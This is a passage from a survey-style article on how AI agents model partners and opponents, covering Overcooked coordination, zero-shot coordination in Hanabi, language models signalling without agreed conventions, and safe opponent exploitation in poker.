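Bayesian delegation also helped when the partner used a different method. Two greedy cooks needed 71.1 steps. Replacing one of them with a Bayesian cook reduced this to 58.9, while replacing one with a cook that had fixed beliefs reduced it to 63.3. In a separate test, 45 people watched pairs of cooks and estimated which subtasks they were doing, and Bayesian delegation matched their judgements better than the other methods did. However, no people played alongside a Bayesian cook, so the results can't be compared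 directly with the human trials of Fictitious Co-Play.

### Practising in many kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play agents learned to work with many partners but in only a few kitchens. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with itself, in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts.

The first test used a simpler game, in which two agents must each step onto a different green square. Self-play agents settle on a fixed habit, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with a partner that has the opposite habit. Fictitious Co-Play agents learn to go wherever the other does not, but fail when someone moves the squares. An agent trained on many arrangements of the squares coped with both unfamiliar partners and moved squares, and came within about 2.5% of a perfect partner's score. In Overcooked, the agent trained in many kitchens outscored agents trained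 with many partners when each played with people, and people rated it more highly.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six partners across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with all of these versions, also across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step. This depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar partners.

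In a trial with 73 people in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens, their agent scored significantly higher than all five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agent had never encountered either kitchen, while four of the five alternatives had trained in them.

### Language models in the kitchen

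Language models can play without practice because they can read a description of the game and reason about it. In *LLM-Coordination* (2023), a GPT-4-turbo agent did better in three of the five original kitchens than agents trained by self-play.

Researchers have since tried to improve such agents by giving them a model of their partner. *ToM2Vec* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. The first prompts the language model to consider its partner's intentions, or trains it to put its partner's reasoning into words. The second learns a numerical summary of the partner and gives that to the language model, which worked better. In Overcooked, the summary raised the average score by 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 as the partner, although the agent had trained only with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. A language model can therefore benefit from modelling its partner even if it never states the partner's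 goal.

The agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) estimates how deeply its partner reasons about it. It gave a weight of 0.75 to 0.93 to the possibility that its partner was not modelling it at all when the partner was a simple planning program, and 0.55 to 0.80 when the partner was an agent trained in a population. The second result is only weak evidence that the trained agent did not reason about its partner's mind, because partners that reason at different depths sometimes choose the same action.

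### What trained agents learn about their partners

An agent trained with many partners might do well because it has a routine that suits almost anyone. It might also have learned to work out what each partner is like and adapt, even though nobody designed it to.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for signs of such learning in agents with a simple memory. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could choose which job its partner did, and was rewarded only for soup. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of a game and improved as the agent saw more of its partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one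 with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the work.

A variety of partners alone did not produce this. Agents that met the same range of partners but couldn't choose their jobs stored much less information about those partners, even less than agents that trained with a single partner.

Zhang and colleagues found similar information in their agent. A classifier could predict from the agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the agent acted on the difference. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it preferred the pot closer to full, to make sure of at least one soup. The same classifier failed on an agent that had trained in many kitchens but only with itself.

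These agents do model their partners implicitly, but the evidence is about ability and next moves, not goals. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent chose its partner's job, so there was no intention for it to infer. Zhang and colleagues say that their agent's internal state captures "broad skill level" rather than what a particular partner intends to do. Outside cooking tasks, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained against varied opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to identify an opponent's strategy (again a policy, not a goal) during a game and find the best reply.

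The original game gives agents little reason to learn more than this. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the game's five kitchens have only onions and one recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about where its partner will go. That paper uses a kitchen with three recipes, where an agent has to infer its partner's choice from the contents of the pot and the ingredients the partner fetches. Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game includes kitchens where only one cook can see the order. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of these, and the other cook has to infer the dish from what its partner carries and puts in the pot. Every method Gessler and colleagues tried did poorly in many of the new kitchens, especially those where agents had to adapt during the game.

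Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that adapts its strategy with the help of labels for its partner's current subgoal, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish.

For a game with one recipe, exposure to many partners and kitchens seems to make explicit goal inference unnecessary. The agents that have done best with people don't have it, and nobody has shown that they contain a hidden version of it. The case for training alone is weaker when partners may want different things. As in the tomato example, designers have to think of the possible preferences beforehand and include partners that have them, much as a goal recognition program needs a list of possible goals. Explicit inference makes it easier to add a goal. A programmer can teach a Bayesian cook a new recipe just by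 describing the recipe's subtasks. Zhang and colleagues' agent would probably need new partners that make the dish and then more practice with them, and each of its two training stages took about a day.

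## Signalling to a partner without an agreed code

The cooks in Overcooked could watch each other work, and a partner who carries a tomato is probably going to use it. A signal such as a light gives no such clue, because its meaning depends on a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of acting or signalling that works only if everyone follows it. Two agents can know that they share a goal and still fail because they never agreed on what a signal means.

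### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a small game of this kind. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and makes one move. She can:

- quit, which ends the game and earns the pair 1 point
- remove the wall at a cost of 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal too
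- turn on a light on Bob's side for free
- leave the light off, also for free.

If Alice hasn't quit, Bob then either quits for 0.5 points or guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Both players know all the rules.

If they had agreed beforehand whether "on" means cat or dog, they would score 10 every time. With a stranger, Bob is as likely to misread the light as to read it correctly, so if he guesses, the pair scores ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees a score of −5 + 10 = 5.

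Alice might have some reason to think that one code is more likely than the other. If Bob shares her code with probability p, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75, so a slight hunch is not enough to justify signalling.

Bob knows what Alice wants and may well guess that she is using the light to tell him about the animal. But Alice doesn't know how he will respond to the light, and she can't work that out from their shared goal.

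### Separately trained Hanabi players

Researchers had already met this problem in the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for artificial agents. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, a player points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. This uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero.

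The team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs to play, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. If your partner points out your only red card and had little other reason to mention it, you can probably play it now. In a move called the finesse, Ann tells Carl about his red 2, although nobody has played the red 1. Ben, whose turn comes next, sees that Carl is about to play the 2 too early. He concludes that Ann expects him to prevent this, so he must be holding the red 1. He plays it without having seen it, and Carl can then play the 2, so one hint gets both cards played.

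Bard and colleagues trained agents separately by the same method and tested how well the ten best played with each other. In two-player games, the agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but much less with each other, and some pairs scored almost zero. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Agents of a second type, which remembered only the last action, all learned nearly the same code, perhaps because fewer codes were available to them.

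### Training that rules out arbitrary codes

The usual name for this problem, zero-shot coordination, comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Developers may agree on a general training method, but they train their agents separately, and the agents must then work together without practising together first.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates its solution with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but separately trained agents often settle on different ones, so a pair can expect only 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the best choice because it is the only one both strangers can single out.

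Other-play leads agents to this choice by changing the partner they train with. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in each game the training program randomly relabels everything that could be swapped without changing the game. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the pair's expected score and φ(π) is the same policy with the labels swapped. In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that always pulls one of them usually misses its partner. In Cat and Dog, it swaps the animals half the time, so any light code averages 0 and removing the wall still earns 5.

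In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The added task in the table is to predict which cards are playable.

| Training | Score with a copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with the added task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the added task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

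The agents score almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, so those scores don't predict how well they will play with a stranger. Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Players kept the points they had scored even if they ran out of lives.

Other-play doesn't rule out every arbitrary code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after the colours are swapped. The method also needs a list of the possible relabellings. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn such equivalences, including some that aren't relabellings. The method in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) doesn't need these equivalences. It simultaneously trains agents that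 reason to successive depths. The other-play researchers had tried something similar, but it didn't work in Hanabi.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Cat and Dog, took a stricter approach. Its agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects sensible play from then on. When a hint identifies a card as green, the agent learns that the card is green, since this would be true even if the hint were random, but infers nothing more. In Cat and Dog, Bob therefore learns nothing from the light and would quit for 0.5, so Alice does better by removing the wall. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored 20.92 without any conventions, about three points less than the self-play agents scored with copies of themselves. Researchers can repeat the process, training a second agent to interpret moves as if the first had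 made them, and so on.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used these agents to measure how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. For each card played, they calculated the probability of a mistake from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared it with how often such plays failed. If plays expected to fail 50% of the time fail only 20% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap was 1.6 points for the first agent in the series, 21.7 for the fifth and 26.2 for people on a website whose players teach each other a system of conventions. The people's lead on this measure was largest for hints that pointed to a different card from the one mentioned, as in the finesse. The fifth agent still had a higher average score than the people. A gap doesn't prove that players share a code, because a partner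 who simply tends to mention playable cards also produces a gap.

### Language models and the "natural" code

Language models share a great deal of knowledge, which might help them settle on the same code. Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner would be independently developed and that it should aim for a high score with that partner. In the first tests, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall.

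In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then decided that a light that is on usually stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog without ever considering quitting. Gemini 3 Pro did well with copies of itself because it used the same code consistently.

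Other models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so even a partner who knew this would have learned nothing from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95% of the time when playing Alice, and quit when playing Bob if they saw only the light.

Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This made play worse, although it should have helped if a model had a natural code. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of games to about 5%, and in the rest it turned the light on for both animals. Rewording the game or translating it into German also changed the models' choices, although the payoffs were the same.

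The table shows how often the newest models in the study removed the wall as Alice at each reasoning setting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Neither a stronger model nor more reasoning reliably solves the problem of signalling without an agreed code. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5, but the smaller GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because its reasoning more often relied on a shared code that did not exist. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.8 and 1.2, with no clear trend.

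The models did no better when they wrote programs to play both roles. In Cat and Dog, the programs averaged 9.75 points when one played both parts and −0.5 when it played with a different model's program. Some programs paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1 and paired "cat" with "off".

### The same written principles for every agent

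Developers who can't agree on a code for every situation might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles and added it to each model's instructions. Each agent had to check whether its signalling code could be replaced by an equivalent one, or whether the players' roles could be swapped. It then had to avoid any action that depended on an arbitrary choice between those alternatives.

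In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points without these principles and exactly 5 with them. When the models instead saw examples of good coordination from three other games, the average was 4.8. With only five games per pairing, it is hard to tell whether the examples helped at all, but they clearly worked less well than the principles, because some pairs shown the examples still failed, while every pair given the principles coordinated reliably.

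The researchers also tried nine games in which each model played with a copy of itself. The table shows how often the pairs failed badly with and without the principles.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar game | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| The same, but Alice can't see which signal she sends | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| A tiny version of Hanabi with one best code | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
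| The same, with two equally good codes | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Choosing a row and a column that meet at a reward | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Crossing a bridge that can't hold both players for long | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Changing places in a narrow tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Ten attempts to pull the same lever | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Both models had trouble with seven of the nine games. The low failure rate for the levers is misleading, because a pair counted as failing only if it missed in all ten rounds.

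The principles reduced most of the failure rates, but they made some results much worse. In the ten-round game, players can use the early rounds to establish a code, and without the principles Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 83. With the principles, both models chose the safe option in every round and scored 50. On the bridge, Grok's failure rate doubled because each player waited for the other to go first, but its average score improved from −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing, which carries a 1,000-point penalty. The principles made no difference in a small version of Hanabi, and they helped programs written by the models in only a few games.

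An automated search later found a shorter principle, that agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This principle worked better than the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Finding a choice that stands out to both

Avoiding arbitrary choices is too cautious if one option stands out to everyone. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find a focal point when the players know different things about each other.

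Suppose one player is a nurse, the other is a pilot, and both must pick the same word from "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "water". If each knows the other's profession, "uniform" is the natural choice because it fits both. If only the nurse knows the other's profession, and the pilot knows that she does, both should choose "cockpit", because the pilot has no reason to think of nurses. If neither knows the other's profession, the best choice is "water", which has nothing to do with either.

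Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models, each playing with a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models found it in only about 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, almost all the models, including Gemini, failed unless the instructions told them to think about what their partner knew. Even then, most succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Typically, at least one player chose the word that fitted its own profession, as though its partner knew that profession.

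Gemini's lead calls for some caution because the same model wrote the scenarios and judged the players' reasoning. The other 13 models were smaller, so the study doesn't show how rival frontier models would do. The failures don't depend on Gemini's judgement, since anyone can check whether two players chose the same word.

### Thinking one step too many

An agent that reasons about its partner can also misjudge how deeply its partner reasons. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* tested this with agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. In its simplest game, two players each choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ.

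Suppose two players need to choose different options but have both just chosen A. A player at depth 0 doesn't consider that its partner might change, so it switches to B. A player at depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A player at depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. The pair succeeds if one player switches and the other stays, which happens when their depths differ by exactly one. Two players at the same depth make the same move and fail again.

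| Pair | Points, out of 75 | Steps to pass each other on a grid (limit 30) | Steps to deliver a soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depths differ by one | 75 | 6 | 44–51 |
| Same depth, or differ by two | 0 | 23–30 | 84–100 |

The harm comes from expecting the wrong depth in a partner, not from the difference in depth itself, and players of equal depth also make this mistake. The adaptive agent from the Overcooked tests, which estimates its partner's depth, scored 70 to 75 with every fixed-depth partner. Two copies of its simplest version scored 0 because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. Adding some randomness raised their score to 68.

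The researchers designed the experiment to expose this problem by fixing each player's depth of reasoning and starting every game with both players making the same choice. The effect was much weaker with three options instead of two, with mismatched pairs scoring 41 to 66 and matched pairs 47 to 74. The researchers also made the models' answers more random in that test, so the results don't show which change weakened the effect more. In Hanabi, Fukushima and Puphal found that depth of reasoning alone did not explain how people's conventions differed from those of the trained agents.

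### Misjudging the partner or missing the problem

A model that signals in Cat and Dog may be bad at predicting how Bob will read the light. Or it may fail to account for the players having no code, and so not try to predict his reading at all. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these two causes, but think both contribute.

The two players in the failed game seem to have gone wrong in different ways. Gemini wrote that the choice of code was arbitrary but used one anyway, so it noticed the problem but was too confident that Bob would understand, or too reluctant to give up 5 points. GPT-5.2 apparently never noticed that there was a second code. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice.

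The success of the written principles suggests that many models can recognise an arbitrary code when told to look for one. But the principles also include how to respond to such a code, so a model could follow them without modelling Bob. Rocca and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of difficulty modelling a partner, because their instructions stated exactly what each player knew and many models still treated private knowledge as shared.

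Researchers could learn more by asking Alice, before she moves, how likely Bob is to read the light as she intends. If she says 95%, she has either misjudged Bob or overlooked the other code, and asking her what else the light could mean would help show which. If she says 50% and signals anyway, her model of Bob is fine and the mistake is in her choice.

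## Opponents in poker and other games

Two players with exactly opposite goals can manage without predicting each other, unlike Alice and Bob, who shared a goal but lost points because they couldn't predict each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so neither has to work out the other's goal. Without knowing its opponent's policy, a player can choose the policy with the best worst-case average payoff. Game theorists call this a minimax policy, and in these games it is also an equilibrium policy. The average payoff it guarantees is the value of the game.

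*Student of Games* (2021) describes a minimax policy as "perfect defence". The guarantee holds even if the opponent is irrational or isn't trying to win. An opponent who plays carelessly, or to show off, can't make the minimax player worse off and may make it better off.

### What perfect defence gives up

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax policy is to choose each move with probability 1/3. It earns 0 on average against everyone. Suppose the opponent shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The expected points per round are then:

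- rock: ¼ − ¼ = 0
- paper: ½ − ¼ = 0.25
- scissors: ¼ − ½ = −0.25

A player who has noticed the habit can play paper every time and win about 25 points in 100 rounds, while the minimax player wins nothing. But if the opponent switches to scissors, a player who keeps playing paper loses 1 point a round, as much as they won in four earlier rounds.

People do look for such habits. Brockbank and Vul, in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, had people play 300 rounds against each other and found strong evidence that they exploited their opponents' patterns. An opponent can also fake a pattern. It might favour rock for 20 rounds, losing about 5 points to a player who always plays paper, then win them back with five rounds of scissors and keep winning the same way. Researchers call this being "taught and exploited".

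A safer way to profit from the habit is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest. This earns 0.17 a round from the opponent that favours rock and loses at most 0.33 a round to anyone, which is two-thirds of constant paper's gain with a third of its maximum loss. Rock protects against a switch to scissors and breaks even against the original habit. Alternating between constant paper and the minimax policy is much riskier. To earn the same 0.17, a player would have to use constant paper in two-thirds of the rounds, and an opponent that switched to scissors would then win 0.67 a round.

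Rock-paper-scissors is unusual in that a minimax player only breaks even on average. In more complex games, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, opponents make mistakes and lose points even to a player who isn't looking for those mistakes. The programs that first beat the best people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate an equilibrium instead of relying on detecting the opponent's weaknesses.

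### Learning an opponent's habits

A poker player who does want to exploit an opponent's weaknesses has to find them even though the opponent's cards often stay hidden. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2005) describes a program that starts with a probability for each policy the opponent might have and updates these probabilities after every hand, as the Bayesian cooks in Overcooked did after every move.

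If a hand ends in a showdown, where both players reveal their cards, the program can match the opponent's actions to the cards they held. If someone folds, the program has to average over all the cards the opponent could have held.

For example, suppose a poker program's opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak card, and always raises with a strong one. The opponent is initially equally likely to be a bluffer, who also raises with 60% of weak cards, or a cautious player, who raises with 20% of them. If the opponent raises and the showdown reveals a weak card, the probability that it is a bluffer rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If the program folds and never sees the card, the probability rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%, where 0.8 and 0.6 are how often each type raises across all cards.

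Southey and colleagues tried three ways of using these probabilities. The program could play the best response to all the possible policies together, to the most probable one, or to one picked at random according to its probability. They tested all three in Leduc hold'em, a game they had invented with a six-card deck. The three did about equally well and learned to exploit opponents within 200 hands. However, those opponents came from the same set of possible policies that the program used, which the researchers acknowledge is the best possible case for the program.

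Full two-player Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, so the program almost never meets the same situation twice. The researchers therefore described each policy with ten numbers. Five cover how the opponent plays, such as how often it bluffs, and five cover how it thinks the program plays. With this model, the program did only slightly better than Vexbot, an existing program that relied on how often the opponent had taken each action.

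Vexbot could wrongly estimate that its opponent always held a winning hand, and so fold every time. The opponent's cards aren't revealed after a fold, so playing more hands would not correct the error.

### Responding safely to an uncertain model

Southey and colleagues assumed that an opponent's policy never changes, an assumption they called unrealistic. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured what happens when a model doesn't fit the opponent. They modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed a best response to each model. They then played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

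Johanson and colleagues also tested a cautious alternative, the restricted Nash response. To compute it, a player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player's strategy. The player then finds an equilibrium of this modified game. In the rock-paper-scissors example, p = 3/4 gives the policy of two-thirds paper and one-third rock. They proved that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model.

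The table shows results for a weak program called A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against all eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The best response wins a very large amount from A60 but loses to every other program. The restricted response gives up most of that gain but is much safer. Its average is higher than the near-equilibrium program's only because A60 is one of the eight opponents. Averaged over all seven models, the restricted responses earned 56, the same as the near-equilibrium program, so a player who chose a model at random would gain nothing over that program. In another test, a program chose among four restricted responses during play according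 to how well each was doing. It won more than the near-equilibrium program from two opponents that none of the four models described.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, added a check on the finished strategy. Their program compares how often the opponent takes each action with how often an equilibrium player would. It treats a difference as real only when the evidence is strong, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the evidence. The program uses this model of the opponent to compute a restricted response, then calculates the most that any opponent could win against that response. It plays the response only if that amount is within a limit set by the user. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the limit.

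Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its worst-case loss. Mixing the best response with the equilibrium strategy, as in the riskier rock-paper-scissors policy, gave a worst-case loss of 2.04 per hand in Leduc hold'em, compared with 0.15 for a restricted response.

That check requires searching the entire game, which is practical only for small games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe methods usually start from a known equilibrium, which nobody can compute for no-limit Texas hold'em. They propose measuring safety against the worst-case payoff of the player's existing approximate strategy, which makes the methods usable but weakens the guarantee.

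### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em without learning from any particular player's habits. It computed a strategy for the whole game through eight days of self-play on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, it searched for better moves in its current situation.

One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm describe this as a very high rate, although the standard error was 2.5. Pluribus also won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands from two other professionals, who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. The humans could adapt, and in the first experiment each kept the same alias throughout, so they could all study each other and Pluribus.

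Pluribus allows for opponents changing their play, but in a general way. When it looks ahead, it assumes that each player might continue with its precomputed strategy or with a version that folds, calls or raises more often. The search gives a low value to a plan that works against only one of these strategies.

The program also considers what others could infer about its own cards. If it bet only with its best hand, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. Before each decision, it works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, and balances its bets so that they reveal little about its cards or intentions.

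This result shows that a program can beat experts without modelling them individually, but no adaptive version played, so it leaves open whether modelling would have helped. Brown and Sandholm left it out because existing methods needed too many hands of play to compete with people in anything but small games.

### More players and mixed motives

Pluribus won without the guarantee against losing on average that an equilibrium strategy gives in two-player poker. Nobody had shown that its method finds an equilibrium with six players, and even if it did, playing that equilibrium would not have guaranteed much. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others.

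With three players on a clock face, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. One player might think of 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and choose 12, another might think of 1, 5 and 9 and choose 5, and the third might think of 3, 7 and 11 and choose 11. Each has followed an equilibrium, but the players at 11 and 12 are only an hour apart. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

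If the players' interests conflict only partly, an agent can still choose the policy with the best worst case, but the other player may not be trying to bring that worst case about. Suppose robot A in the warehouse prepares for a robot B that is trying to crash into it. A's minimax policy is to choose the left or right aisle with equal probability. Its expected cost is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 if B goes left and ½ × 0 + ½ × 12 = 6 if B goes right. Against the real B, always going left has an expected cost of only 5, and knowing B's goal would reduce that to 1.

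Some researchers have extended safe responses to such games. Damer and Gini's method in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets an agent balance its confidence in a prediction against the risk it will accept. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) adapts the restricted response to several players by assuming that each player follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays its own best response.

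### Inferring goals, observations and future states

A model of other agents is more useful to a learning agent when they are neither its opponents nor copies of itself. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces Self Other-Modeling, a method for inferring which of a fixed set of goals another agent is pursuing. The agent works out which goal would have led it to act as the other did.

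The agent's neural network takes in the situation, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other agent's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped. It compares the predicted action with the one the other agent took, then adjusts the guessed goal to make that action more likely. In most of the experiments, it made ten adjustments after each move.

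One test was a game with coins of three colours. Each of two agents is assigned a colour that the other can't see, and they share a score:

score = (coins of A's colour)² + (coins of B's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

If the agents have different colours and collect three coins of each of those colours, they score 18. Also collecting three coins of the third colour would halve their score, so an agent needs to know its partner's colour to tell which coins to avoid. The agent that inferred its partner's colour scored higher than an agent with no model of its partner. It also scored higher than two agents that learned to predict the partner's actions without inferring a goal. The game strongly favours goal inference, because the score depends directly on the partner's hidden colour and there are only three possibilities.

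The method also assumes that both agents would act the same way if they had the same goal. The office experiment with reward machines showed how this assumption can fail when the other agent follows different rules. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) allows goals to change. Its agent updates a probability for each goal after every action and uses earlier games to set the starting probabilities for the next game.

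Many environments don't come with a list of possible goals, so later methods learn an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises the other agent, by training a network to predict something about it. LIAM (2021) predicts the other agent's current observations and next action. Because the next action alone may give little indication of the agent's goal, OMG (2024) predicts a future state of the environment, which its designers treat as the agent's subgoal. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) credits OMG with adapting better to unfamiliar opponents than action-based methods.

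An agent may not want the future state that a model predicts for it. For example, a model may correctly predict that a goalkeeper will soon concede a goal, even though the goalkeeper is trying to prevent it.

### A mixture of four predictors

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether any one of these predictions is the right one to use everywhere. In rock-paper-scissors, a player mainly needs to know the opponent's next move, while in chess it also needs to foresee later positions. Their method, MIX, learns several predictions and lets the task determine how much weight each gets:

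1. Four networks read the agent's own observations and previous action. One learns to predict the opponents' next actions, one their current observations, one the state of the game a step or two ahead, and one the agent's own total reward over the next few steps.
2. A further network assigns weights to the four resulting embeddings and adds them into one. It can use different weights for different parts of the embeddings.
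3. The agent's policy uses the combined embedding together with its observations. The policy and the weights train together to increase the agent's reward, while each predictor trains only on its own prediction.

The predictors need the opponents' data during training, but the finished agent uses only its own observations. The researchers compared this agent with LIAM, OMG, MeLIBA (which predicts actions), and an agent with no opponent model. They also tested each of the four predictors alone.

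| Environment | The agent's task | Predictors that did well alone | MIX and existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Play repeated hands with three possible cards | Opponent's observations; future state | MIX and LIAM did best |
| Predator-prey | Touch exactly one of three predators, seeing only nearby ones | Own future reward | MIX did best |
| Foraging | Collect food, some of which needs two agents | Own future reward | OMG matched MIX when opponents were fairly similar |
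| Football | Score against a goalkeeper and five defenders | Opponents' actions | MIX did best |

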